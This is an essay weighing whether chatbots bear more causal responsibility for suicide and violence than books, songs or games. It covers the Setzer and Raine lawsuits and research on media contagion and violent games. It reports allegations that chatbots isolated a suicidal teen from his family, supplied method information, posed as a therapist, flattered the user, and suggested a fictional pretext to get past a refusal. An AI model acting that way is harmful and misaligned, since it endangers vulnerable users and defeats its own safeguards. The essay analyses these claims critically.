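# Does an interactive, personalized AI bear more causal responsibility for harm than a book or song?

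## The comparison and the meanings of "responsible"

When someone dies by suicide or attacks other people after long contact with a book, a song or a film, relatives, reporters and courts have often asked whether the work had a part in it. In recent years they have begun to ask the same about chatbots. A fixed work, such as a book, song, film or article, has the same content for everyone and does not change in response to its audience. A conversational AI system, or chatbot, generates each reply from the conversation so far and, in some products, from stored facts about the user. Whether this makes a chatbot more responsible for harm depends partly on how such systems influence people and partly on what "responsible" means, because the word covers several things that can come apart. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.)

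The deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, have strongly influenced the argument. Both families sued. Most of what the public knows about the teenagers' conversations with chatbots comes from the two sides' lawyers, so it consists of allegations and responses rather than findings.

### What the families allege and the companies answer

Setzer was 14 and lived in Florida. He began using Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, in April 2023 and died in February 2024, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. He talked mostly with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, says that in 2023 he left the basketball team, his grades dropped and he kept to his room, and that a tutor and a therapist did not seem to help.

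Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot engaged her son in sexual role-play, presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She said it never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person. Tech Justice Law, which represents the parents, adds that a character urged him to stay "loyal" to it and that the system repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide. In their last exchange, soon before he died, he asked the character what it would say if he came home to it right then, and it encouraged him to do so.

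The meaning of these messages is disputed. In an earlier conversation, the character had asked whether he was considering suicide. He said he feared a painful death, and the character replied, in part, that this was no good reason to hold back. News reports have often quoted that line as encouragement. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* quotes more of the reply, including "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!", and reads the whole as a clumsy plea against suicide. The fuller text makes that the better reading, although a boy in distress could still have fixed on the one bad sentence. Freethink also suggests that the system treated "coming home" literally, as a move in a fantasy game. That may be right, and it would count against anything like intent, but it has little bearing on cause, since words can push a person whether or not their source understood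 how he would take them.

Accounts of the safeguards also conflict. Garcia told the senators that the platform had no mechanism to protect her son. Kevin Frazier and three other legal scholars, writing in Techdirt's *Human Problems*, point out that, according to the complaint itself, the system had promptly halted earlier exchanges about suicide.

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, defended itself against the suit more on legal than factual grounds. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* quotes its objection that the claims "would impose liability for expressive content". Google, which Garcia also sued, said it had no role in the death. A federal judge let the main claims go forward in May 2025.

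Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT in the months before his death. He began using it regularly in September 2024 for geometry and chemistry homework. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. In December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming. The parents allege that from January ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, that in March he told it about attempts nobody else knew of, and that in April, shortly before he died, it offered to help him write a suicide note.

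They put great weight on isolation. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, whereas it had "seen it all". When he talked about confiding in his mother, ChatGPT said it was wise to hold off for now. He wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to.

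The parents also allege in the complaint that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm in December and more than 20 a week by April, 377 in all. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI had replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to stay in them. In *Written Testimony* to the same Senate subcommittee, Matthew Raine (2025) said that over those months the chatbot went from homework helper to confidant to "suicide coach".

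In court in November 2025, OpenAI's lawyers called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, Insurance Journal (2025) reports. They said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that he had told it that people around him ignored his cries for help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they also argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family had quoted only parts of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed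 to act".

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. The parents' own complaint describes ChatGPT gently suggesting that Adam reach out for help, then continuing the conversation each time. It also quotes a message in which Adam said his suicidal thoughts began at about age 11. The same transcript can contain a hundred referrals and months of harmful replies. The earlier thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT did not create the danger, but they don't show whether ChatGPT increased it.

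The parents agree that ChatGPT at first resisted one of Adam's questions and answered after he used the pretext of building a fictional character. But they allege that ChatGPT had earlier suggested this workaround by telling him it could help if he was asking for a piece of writing. Their most quoted figure is that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline presumably counts as a mention.

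A San Francisco judge joined the Raine case with 12 others in early 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October, partly over similar harms.

### The sceptics' case

Some observers see blaming AI for harm as a repeat of earlier complaints about other media. Freethink notes that the parents of a 19-year-old sued Ozzy Osbourne in 1985 over the song "Suicide Solution", that Judas Priest faced a suit in 1990 over supposed subliminal messages, and that later plaintiffs blamed the online game *EverQuest* and the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. These suits generally failed. Frazier and his co-authors in Techdirt trace the habit of blaming new media back through role-playing games, heavy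 metal and comic books to the printing press. Character Technologies' motion to dismiss, which Futurism quotes, likened Garcia's claim to "earlier dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games".

The scholars in Techdirt also explain why they think the blame is misplaced. Suicide has no single cause, and risk comes from a combination of things such as trauma, isolation, loss and poor access to care. According to the complaint and press reports, Setzer had several known risk factors, including anxiety, depression, lack of sleep and withdrawal from teachers and peers. The scholars argue that technology often acts "less as a cause than a mirror", and that a grieving family sues the company because it cannot sue a failing mental health system.

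Past panics are a good reason not to read a chat log backwards from a death and find the cause in every line. But they are a guide to chatbots only to the extent that chatbots work the way songs do, which is the question at issue. Some of the old lawsuits failed because the law protects speech, and those rulings don't show whether the works caused harm. Freethink concedes that the Daenerys character "certainly failed to warn anyone" about Setzer. A song can't be faulted for that, because it receives no messages. Even if a death has no single cause, a chatbot may be one of several. Techdirt acknowledges that in some situations the harm would not have occurred without the AI service, though it concludes that technology does not cause suicide.

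### How a chatbot produces a reply

ChatGPT and Character.AI both run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how probable each possible next word or part of a word is. The program picks one, usually a likelier one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

The model starts from the company's standing instructions, which users normally do not see, and both sides of the conversation so far, up to a length limit. Some products add stored notes from earlier conversations; the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age and his remark that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". A change in any of this text changes the probabilities for what the model writes next, so two users who type the same question can get different answers. Even the same input can lead to different replies, because the model usually chooses each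 piece of text partly by chance.

The model normally stays the same while a person talks to it, but the text it works from grows. If someone writes about despair for an hour, more talk of despair becomes a likely continuation. The chatbot's earlier replies are also part of that text, so a tone can reinforce itself.

Training determines which continuations count as likely. Developers first adjust the model to predict an enormous amount of text. They then typically have people compare or rate candidate replies, and adjust the model towards the kind that people approve of. This makes chatbots helpful and polite. It can also make them sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good, because people often like to hear that they are right. The Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately heightened this tendency in GPT-4o, the model Adam used.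 According to ABA Journal, OpenAI has said that it trained ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, and acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended.

An author may write with a despairing reader in mind, and two readers may find very different things on one page, but a book's text does not change in response to what a reader reveals. It therefore lacks responsiveness, which means that what is said depends on what this particular listener has said or revealed. Personalization is a looser term for tailoring content to one person's known or inferred traits. It can occur without any conversation, as when an advertiser aims a message at new parents. Responsiveness does not inherently favour harm. Because its replies depend on the user's words, a chatbot could echo a suicidal mood, but it can also recognize one and point to help. OpenAI claims that its chatbot did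 so, citing a count of 100 referrals.

### Cause, contribution, blame and liability

Suppose Dana lends her neighbour Tom a bicycle. A mechanic serviced the brakes that morning and carelessly left a bolt loose. Tom rides down a steep hill, the brakes fail, and he breaks his wrist.

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. The loose bolt, Dana's loan, and Tom's choice of the steep road are all but-for causes. Many causes pass this test, and it does not rank them.

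Causal contribution is how much one cause contributes to an outcome compared with the others. Most people would say the bolt contributed more than the loan. Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees, but the title question makes sense only if something like degrees exists, because it compares amounts of causal responsibility.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame for an outcome. It usually requires knowledge and control as well as causation. Dana did not know about the bolt, so she is not to blame. If she had felt the brakes slip the day before and kept quiet, her loan would have played the same causal role, but she would deserve some blame.

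Legal liability is a legal obligation to pay or otherwise answer for harm. It can fall on a person who did nothing wrong. In many legal systems, the owner of the repair shop must pay for the mechanic's carelessness even if the owner was on holiday at the time. A person who did cause harm can also escape liability. In American negligence law, the Techdirt scholars explain, a plaintiff must show both a but-for cause and a "proximate" cause, which is one connected closely enough to the harm for the law to recognize. They expect most suits over chatbots to fail there.

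OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death can mean different things depending on which of these senses is meant. If he would have lived without ChatGPT, the statement is false in the but-for sense. It could still be true in the sense that decides a lawsuit, so his parents could prove but-for causation and still lose.

### Four questions

The comparison between a chatbot and a book or song therefore breaks up into four questions.

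1. Does conversational AI raise the risk of suicide or violence more than fixed works do? This is about whole populations, and it calls for statistics.
2. When a particular death has followed, did the chatbot contribute more to it than a book or song would have?
3. Are the makers of a chatbot more blameworthy than an author, a musician or a publisher?
4. Can the system itself be responsible, apart from the people who built it?

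The answers can differ because a chatbot can lower the overall risk of suicide and still be a but-for cause of some deaths. In an invented example, 100 people in a large group would die by suicide in a given year without chatbots. With chatbots, 20 of those people find help and live, but 10 others die who would otherwise have lived, so deaths fall from 100 to 90. Audience size also matters. A song or news report that has a faint effect on each person but reaches many more people could be associated with more deaths than a chatbot that strongly affects a few.

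Blame also varies independently of causal contribution. A company that could not have foreseen a harm may be blameless even if its product contributed a great deal, and a publisher who knowingly pressed a dangerous text on a vulnerable reader would be blameworthy even if the text made little difference. A musician almost never learns who is listening or what state they are in. But if the Raines' account of the 377 flagged messages is right, OpenAI's systems held a running record of one user's decline, though that does not show whether anyone at the company saw it.

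An AI system is not to blame for harm merely because it helped cause it. The loose bolt helped break Tom's wrist, but nobody blames the bolt. To blame a chatbot the way we blame the mechanic, someone would have to show that it has knowledge and control of its own.

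## How fixed works spread or prevent suicide

To tell whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide more than fixed works do, we need to know how much fixed works raise it. Researchers have tried to measure this since the 1960s, mostly by counting suicides before and after a news story, book or television series reached a large audience. They call a rise in suicides after a report or portrayal of suicide the Werther effect, named after a novel by Goethe. The Papageno effect, named after a character in a Mozart opera, is the protection that stories of surviving a suicidal crisis may give.

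### Goethe's novel and the missing wave

*The Sorrows of Young Werther* came out in 1774. Its hero loves a woman engaged to another man, and at the end he kills himself. The book was a sensation across Europe, and young men dressed like Werther. Authorities in Leipzig, Copenhagen and parts of Italy banned it for fear that readers would copy his suicide. Introductions to German literature still say that a wave of suicides followed.

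The literary scholar Katja Mellmann (2013), in *Was man wissen kann* ("What one can know"), calls the wave of suicides a myth. Drawing mainly on searches by the scholars Achim Hölter and Martin Andree, she lists 15 deaths that somebody linked to the novel, two of them as late as the 1830s. The evidence for nearly all of them is a remark by a third party. One entry rests on a letter in which the physicist Lichtenberg asks a friend whether the story is true. The only possible first-hand testimony is a set of letters by an army captain, which may not be authentic.

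Andree suspects that many more cases went unrecorded. Mellmann answers that the novel's enemies badly wanted to prove it dangerous and would have documented any clear case in detail. This argument is good but not conclusive, since a newspaper wrote in 1777 that it could report more such deaths but would not, to spare the families. Nobody has reliable suicide figures for the period, so a modest rise could have gone undetected, though a large epidemic is much less plausible.

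Mellmann also argues that the story survives because people look for a cause when something frightening happens, and prefer to find only one. Writers on the Werther deaths, past and present, rarely ask what else was wrong in the person's life. Her suggestion that we evolved to look for a single cause is speculative, but the habit is easy to recognize.

### Phillips and his critics

The sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" and ran the first large test of it, in *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974). He took suicides that had made the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967 and looked up how many Americans died by suicide in the month of each story, or in the following month if the story ran after the 23rd. For the expected number, he averaged the same month in the year before and the year after, which allows for the seasons and any steady trend.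 For example, a Ku Klux Klan leader died by suicide on 1 November 1965, when newspapers revealed his Jewish background. The country recorded 1,710 suicides that month, 58 more than the expected 1,652, which was the average of 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966.

Suicides rose after 26 of 33 stories and fell after seven. If the stories had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 26 rises would occur by chance about seven times in 10,000. Over the month of publication and the month after, excess suicides again averaged 58 per story.

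The timing and publicity are more persuasive evidence than the total. When a story ran in the first half of a month, 98% of the two-month excess fell in that same month. When it ran in the second half, only 47% did, as one would expect if the deaths followed the stories. The rise was also larger, about 51 deaths compared with 22, when the *New York Daily News*, then the country's most popular paper, also put the story on its front page. In Britain, suicides rose by 13.5% after the two stories that made the front page of the *Daily Mirror* and fell slightly after the others, although two stories are a very small sample.

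Phillips found evidence against two other explanations for the rise in suicides. Suicides rose after only five of eight presidents' deaths, which is close to chance, but if grief drove the rise, those deaths should have had an even bigger effect. The front-page story also came before the rise. If worsening conditions in society had caused both the famous suicide and the others, the story should have fallen in the middle of the wave.

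Later researchers were less sure. In *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), Ira Wasserman extended the data to 1977 and suggested that prominent suicides may be more common in economic downturns, when suicide rises anyway. After he adjusted for unemployment and war, front-page stories in general had no effect, but stories about celebrities still did. *Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, 2018), a review of 163 studies, describes later work by Steven Stack and James Hittner. Stack found that Wasserman had missed about three-quarters of the celebrity stories. With a fuller list, he found that suicides increased after those of entertainers and politicians, and increased less after those of people who were not famous. Hittner reanalysed Phillips's data in 2005 with a different statistical correction and found no association.

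National totals also don't show whether the people who died had seen the story, and better statistics cannot fix this. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for a whole group is known as the ecological fallacy. A few studies have examined individual cases instead. After a popular television reporter died in Quebec in 1999, researchers read 79 coroners' files from the following weeks and found direct evidence of his influence in ten. In Taiwan, other researchers interviewed 63 people who had attempted suicide soon after a young singer's death. Of these, 68% had seen the coverage and 37% said that it had influenced them. These studies show that the story reached some of the people concerned, but not what those people would have done without it.

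Newspaper strikes let researchers test whether suicides fall when the stories stop. Jerome Motto found no drop during strikes in seven American cities, but he found a drop among women during a much longer strike in Detroit. Researchers studying a 140-day strike in New York found a lower rate only among women under 35. These findings are weak support for the idea that news stories spread suicide, and they come from subgroups, where chance findings are common.

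Still, Pirkis and colleagues found at least some evidence of harm in 47 of 56 newspaper studies, and the newer studies come from several continents and often use daily figures. They think it reasonable to call the link causal. That seems right for heavy coverage of a well-known person's death, but a count of studies doesn't show how large the effect is.

### How large the effect is

The best estimate comes from *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020), which found 31 usable studies of news reports about real deaths and based its main results on the 20 with a moderate risk of bias. In the weeks after media reported a celebrity's suicide (typically about four), there were 13% more suicides than expected. This is a rate ratio (RR) of 1.13, the rate after exposure divided by the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval,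 which allows for chance but not for bias, is 1.08 to 1.18. When reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

For suicide reporting in general, the ratio was 1.002, which is indistinguishable from no effect. That is the change for each additional article, usually over a single day, whereas the 1.13 is for all print and broadcast coverage of a celebrity's death, so comparing the two doesn't show that only reporting on celebrities matters. General reporting also includes articles about prevention and recovery, which might cancel out harmful ones.

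Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning studies with striking results were more likely to be published. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* also points out that researchers have often picked the celebrities themselves without saying how, and they may pick the deaths that seemed to have an impact. Both problems would make the average too high. But the average also covers very different events. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily South Korean figures from 2005 to 2018 and found 16.4% more suicides within a day of the reports, with women and younger people more affected. So 13% is a reasonable middle figure for a famous death, though quite possibly too high.

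### From story to act

Researchers usually explain the effect as a series of steps. A person notices the story, identifies with the one who died, comes to see suicide as possible or acceptable, and then imitates it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Phillips found that suicides rose more after a suicide that got more publicity, and many later studies have supported this. In Japan, Michiko Ueda and colleagues studied 109 celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by 5.5% on average over ten days, and by 6.3% after the most heavily reported deaths.

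Identification means that people see themselves in the person who died. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, which examines the period around the death of the actor Robin Williams, describes it as most likely when the two share an age or gender, or when the public greatly admired the person who died. Stack's work on American television news fits this. Months with a publicized suicide had on average ten extra suicides among people over 64, and 19 extra when the person in the news was also elderly. Identification is hard to isolate in celebrity suicides, because celebrities get both more admiration and more coverage. Notorious people help to separate the two, because they also get a great deal of coverage, but researchers have found no rise after the suicides of famous people whom the public saw as villains.

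The next step, learning that the act is possible or acceptable, is the hardest to observe. Wide coverage might make suicide look like a normal response to trouble, and details might bring a particular method to mind. The 30% rise in deaths by the reported method is strong evidence that people pick up details, but only weak evidence that they come to find suicide more acceptable, since someone already set on dying could pick up a detail without changing their attitude.

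Most laboratory experiments on stories about suicide have found little effect. Two American teams gave college students news articles about either suicide or another topic and found almost no differences between the groups in mood, attitudes or suicide risk afterwards. In older experiments, students said they would not imitate a suicide they had read about, though some predicted that other people would. But most students are not close to suicide, and questionnaire answers may be poor predictors of what people do in a crisis. If a story mainly affects a few vulnerable readers, experiments on student volunteers are unlikely to detect the effect.

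### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

Fiction might work differently, because viewers know that nobody has died. The test case is *13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix drama about a 17-year-old girl's suicide, released at the end of March 2017. Prevention groups objected that it made asking for help look useless and suggested that a suicide might benefit other people.

Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues reported a marked rise in suicides among American boys aged 10 to 17 in the months after the series' release. Daniel Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, doubted this. He thought a story about a girl should affect girls more, and that Bridge's team had not accounted for the strong upward trend in suicide, especially among boys between 2016 and 2017. After he removed the trend, the rise among boys in April was no larger than the rise in March, when hardly anyone could have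 seen the series. He found no rise in later months. Girls showed a small rise in April alone, but it was not statistically significant.

In a *Formal Comment* (2020), Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied that boys may identify with the girl's distress and that boys account for most suicide deaths at that age. They are more convincing than Romer here. Romer's stronger objection concerns the rise in March, which, according to his *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Bridge's team attributed to advance publicity. He finds it implausible that advertising a series could do as much harm as the series itself, and their explanation does look made to fit the data.

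Other data are inconclusive. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of research on the series, describes a study by Mark Sinyor and colleagues in Ontario, where 264 people under 30 died by suicide in the nine months after the release, 40 more than expected. The increase was about as large among females as among males, which removes one of Romer's objections, at least for Canada. The same review describes a later study by Romer of Americans aged 10 to 29, in which he found no effect after adjusting for seasonal patterns and trends. Youth suicide was already rising in the United States, so the result depends heavily on how one estimates what the rate would have been without the series.

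Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, pooled the two best studies of fiction and suicide deaths and got an RR of 1.18. Both studies were about *13 Reasons Why*, and members of the review team had led both. The team reanalysed the data with a separate term for March, the month of publicity, which keeps that month's deaths out of the comparison but doesn't explain why they were high. When the team added four weaker studies of older programmes, only one of which had found a rise, the estimate stayed at 1.18, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.40. An earlier analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson found no imitation of fiction. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object, fairly, that he mixed laboratory experiments with population studies and left out several important ones.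 It is plausible that *13 Reasons Why* had a harmful effect, but the evidence that fiction in general has one is weak.

### Songs and *Final Exit*

Songs have prompted well-known lawsuits but little good research. In 1992 Stack and Jim Gundlach compared 49 American metropolitan areas and reported that white residents had higher suicide rates where radio stations played more country music. Edward Maguire and Jeffrey Snipes could not reproduce the result. Even a solid correlation would have been hard to interpret, because cities where country music is popular differ from others in many ways. Studies of individual listeners have a similar problem, since people who already feel hopeless may look for music that matches their mood.

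*Final Exit*, a best-seller of 1991, is a more revealing case because it gave practical advice. It addressed people with terminal illnesses, but critics feared that people with depression would use it. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City in the year before and the year after it came out. Deaths by one of the means in the book rose substantially, but the total number of suicides did not. The researchers also examined 144 deaths from the second year by means that the book discusses. In 15 of them, they found signs that the person had used the book, such as a copy at the scene or a note modelled on one in the book. Six of those 15 people had no evidence of serious physical illness. The team found a similar pattern for the whole United States, with more deaths by certain means and no change in the total.

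Pirkis and colleagues conclude that the book influenced how some people died, but that it is unclear whether anyone died who would otherwise have lived. An unchanged total is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one, because even 15 extra deaths could fall within the ordinary variation of a big city's figures. The book's author, Derek Humphry, complained that coroners tend to attribute the deaths of terminally ill readers to their illness, which makes readers with mental illness appear to be a larger share of the suicides than they are. If he is right, the official totals miss some suicides, and it is a little less certain that the total did not change.

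The book was probably a but-for cause of the particular way some of the 15 died, but nobody knows whether they would have lived through that year without it. The parents in the chatbot lawsuits allege that chatbots influenced both how their children died and whether they died at all. Evidence that a chatbot influenced how someone died is not evidence that it influenced whether they died.

### Stories that protect

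In *The Magic Flute*, Papageno becomes suicidal when he thinks he has lost the woman he loves, but *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* notes that his friends help him find other ways to cope. The idea behind the Papageno effect is that identifying with someone in a story can help prevent suicide as well as spread it. A reader who sees himself in someone who got through a crisis may learn that he can too.

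Researchers can test protective stories in randomized trials, but testing harmful stories this way would be unethical. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) randomly gave 172 patients, nearly all of them in hospital, an article about either a person who coped with a suicidal crisis or an unrelated topic. They measured suicidal thoughts before reading, just after and a week later. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) did much the same with 299 teenagers and a video about a boy who gets help, and followed them for four weeks. Because researchers in such trials assign the stories at random and know who saw which one, neither the ecological fallacy nor a national trend can explain a difference between the groups.

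*Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* summarizes research in which stories of hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts, and cites a meta-analysis in which vulnerable people benefited most. But the trials measure thoughts, usually over days or weeks. Suicide is rare enough that a trial measuring deaths would need an enormous number of participants. The role of identification is also less simple than the theory suggests. In an experiment by Florian Arendt and colleagues with 112 Austrian students, the hopeful article seemed to protect those who did not identify with its main character.

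In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a caller who finds a reason to live, titled with the telephone number of the national suicide prevention line. Niederkrotenthaler and another group of colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2021 that during the 34 days when the song drew the most attention, the line received about 7% more calls than expected and the country had about 5.5% fewer suicides, a difference of 245 deaths. The true fall in suicides could be under 1%, and the evidence comes from a single song with an unusually explicit message. The study's design has much the same weaknesses as that of the celebrity studies, so it would be inconsistent to accept the harm from news reports and dismiss the benefit here.

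Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *A "Papageno" Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, filmed young people talking about how they overcame a crisis and asked others with recent suicidal thoughts whether the films were acceptable and appropriate. They had no comparison group, so they could not test whether the films work, but the study is a step towards a trial.

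### What share of the deaths is extra

A rate ratio can be turned into a share of deaths. Suppose that *E* people would have died by suicide in some period without a media report. With the report, the number is RR × *E*. The extra deaths are the difference, (RR − 1) × *E*. Dividing them by all the deaths that occurred gives the excess fraction:

excess fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

Ontario had 264 deaths where researchers expected 224, so the relative risk (RR) is 264/224, or 1.18, and the excess fraction is 40/264, or 15%. For celebrity suicides, an RR of 1.13 gives an excess fraction of 0.13/1.13, or 11.5%. The RR's confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.18 puts that fraction between 7.4% and 15.3%.

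If the 1.13 is right, about 115 of every 1,000 suicides in the weeks after such reports are above the expected number. The calculation only compares two totals, so it does not show which 115 are the extra ones, and those deaths look no different from the others.

The 1,000 deaths also did not each have an 11.5% chance of being due to the report. Some of the people who died never saw it, so their chance was presumably close to zero and the chance for others must have been higher. If half the population saw the coverage, both halves had the same risk beforehand, and the report affected only those who saw it, the RR among those who saw it would be 1.26 and their excess fraction about 21%. Among those who saw it and were already in crisis, that fraction could be higher still.

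Prevention can also hide harm, as in the earlier example of chatbots that save some people and harm others. If 100 people would have died without a report, and the report causes 30 deaths and prevents 17, the total is 113 deaths and the excess fraction is 11.5%, as before. But the report caused 30 of the 113 deaths, or 27%.

Timing can also hide a report's effect. The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in the 1890s that suggestion only hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. Phillips rejected this, but it is probably true of some deaths. If a report brings a death forward from the fourth week to the first, a four-week count shows no excess. Yet without the report, that person would have lived three weeks longer, and in that time the crisis might have passed or someone might have intervened.

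For these reasons, if the RR is free of bias, the share of the group's deaths that would not have happened as and when they did without the exposure is at least as large as the excess fraction. Publication bias or a badly drawn trend line inflates the RR and the fraction with it. For any one person, the probability can be higher or lower than the group's figure.

An excess fraction exceeds one half only when the RR is above 2, and none of the pooled estimates for news reports or fiction is close to 2. An RR for chatbots would have the same limits, but a company's logs could show what each user had read and when, whereas researchers who study newspapers have to guess who read the story.

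## Violence against others after films, games and chatbots

Linking a killing to a film or game is harder than linking a suicide to a news report. Millions of people play the same games for years, so exposure seldom has a clear start date, and serious attacks are rare. Psychologists have therefore mostly studied milder aggression, such as hitting and school fights, and argued about what it implies for serious violence.

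### How violent media might make people aggressive

Some of the proposed effects fade quickly. Exciting scenes raise the heart rate, and someone who is worked up may react more angrily to an insult. Violent images may also bring hostile thoughts to mind for a while, which psychologists call priming. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* that priming explains most of the short-term results on games.

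Other explanations involve learning. According to the General Aggression Model, a theory associated with the psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman, violent games let players rehearse scripts until they come automatically. A script is a remembered pattern of how a situation goes, for example that a shove calls for a punch. Games also reward the rehearsal, for example with extra lives, bursts of music and high scores (Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken, 2008, *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching*). Desensitization means that people who see a lot of violence stop finding it upsetting, which may remove one of the things that keep them from acting violently.

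A game's effect on aggression should disappear soon after play ends if it comes mainly from arousal and priming, but should grow over years of play if scripts and desensitization matter more.

### The dispute over violent games

Earlier estimates of the effect were larger. Polman and colleagues cite a 2004 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which Anderson found a correlation between violent games and aggression of 0.26 in the better studies and 0.14 in the rest. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. But a survey taken at one time can't show whether games make children aggressive or aggressive children choose violent games.

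*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined only studies that followed the same young people over time, for between three months and four years. There were 24 such studies, with over 17,000 participants. After adjusting for how aggressive each person was at the start, the effect was 0.106. It fell to 0.078 when every other available control was added, which means that a child whose violent play was one standard deviation above another's would later be, on average, 0.078 standard deviations more aggressive. Scientific American reports that Hull designed the analysis to answer critics of earlier work, and that the changes in behaviour were not big.

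Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, said that Prescott's team had missed several studies and listed some effects as larger than the original papers did, though they acknowledged that the team might have obtained extra analyses. Drummond's team found a pooled effect of 0.059 across 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They had said in advance that they would treat any effect below 0.10 as too small to matter, so they counted this as evidence against a meaningful effect.

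The conclusion depends heavily on that threshold. Drummond and colleagues mention that one of their reviewers wanted it as low as 0.04, where both teams' averages would count as meaningful, and another wanted it as high as 0.2, where neither would. The averages are close, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.053 to 0.102 for Prescott's, 0.034 to 0.084 for Drummond's).

More importantly, Anderson had found larger effects in the best studies, while Drummond and colleagues found smaller ones. They gave each study points for practices such as using a standard measure of aggression, getting independent ratings of the games' violence and publishing the analysis plan beforehand. In the higher-scoring studies, the effect was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. Studies whose introductions cited no contrary evidence had an average effect of 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the others, which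 suggests that researchers' expectations influenced some results. The 0.012 comes from an exploratory analysis, but the pattern is hard to explain if the effect is real and sizeable.

Longer studies also had slightly smaller effects, the opposite of what one would expect if scripts and desensitization built up. Researchers who believe in the effect reply, as in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, that some studies will miss an effect that is typically small, and they include the long-term experiment by Kühn and colleagues among these. This is a reasonable explanation for a single null result but a weak one for a pooled estimate near zero. Violent games most likely have a very small average effect on ordinary aggression, or none.

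### From school fights to killings

Prescott's studies measured events such as hitting someone or being sent to the principal's office for fighting, according to Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*. Many laboratory experiments use even milder substitutes, such as how loud a blast of noise a student gives an opponent. Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment whose outcome is serious injury.

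After two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, many people partly blamed *Doom* and other games that the attackers reportedly played. President Clinton commissioned a report from the Surgeon General, which found a strong link between violent media and short-term aggression. But *Media Violence and Aggression* quotes a summary of that report as saying that the aggression "stopped far short of breaking limbs or committing murder". A large review, *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003), however, describes effects on severe violence as smaller than those on mild aggression but still substantial, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.32. For games, the later, better-controlled studies make the upper end of that range hard to believe.

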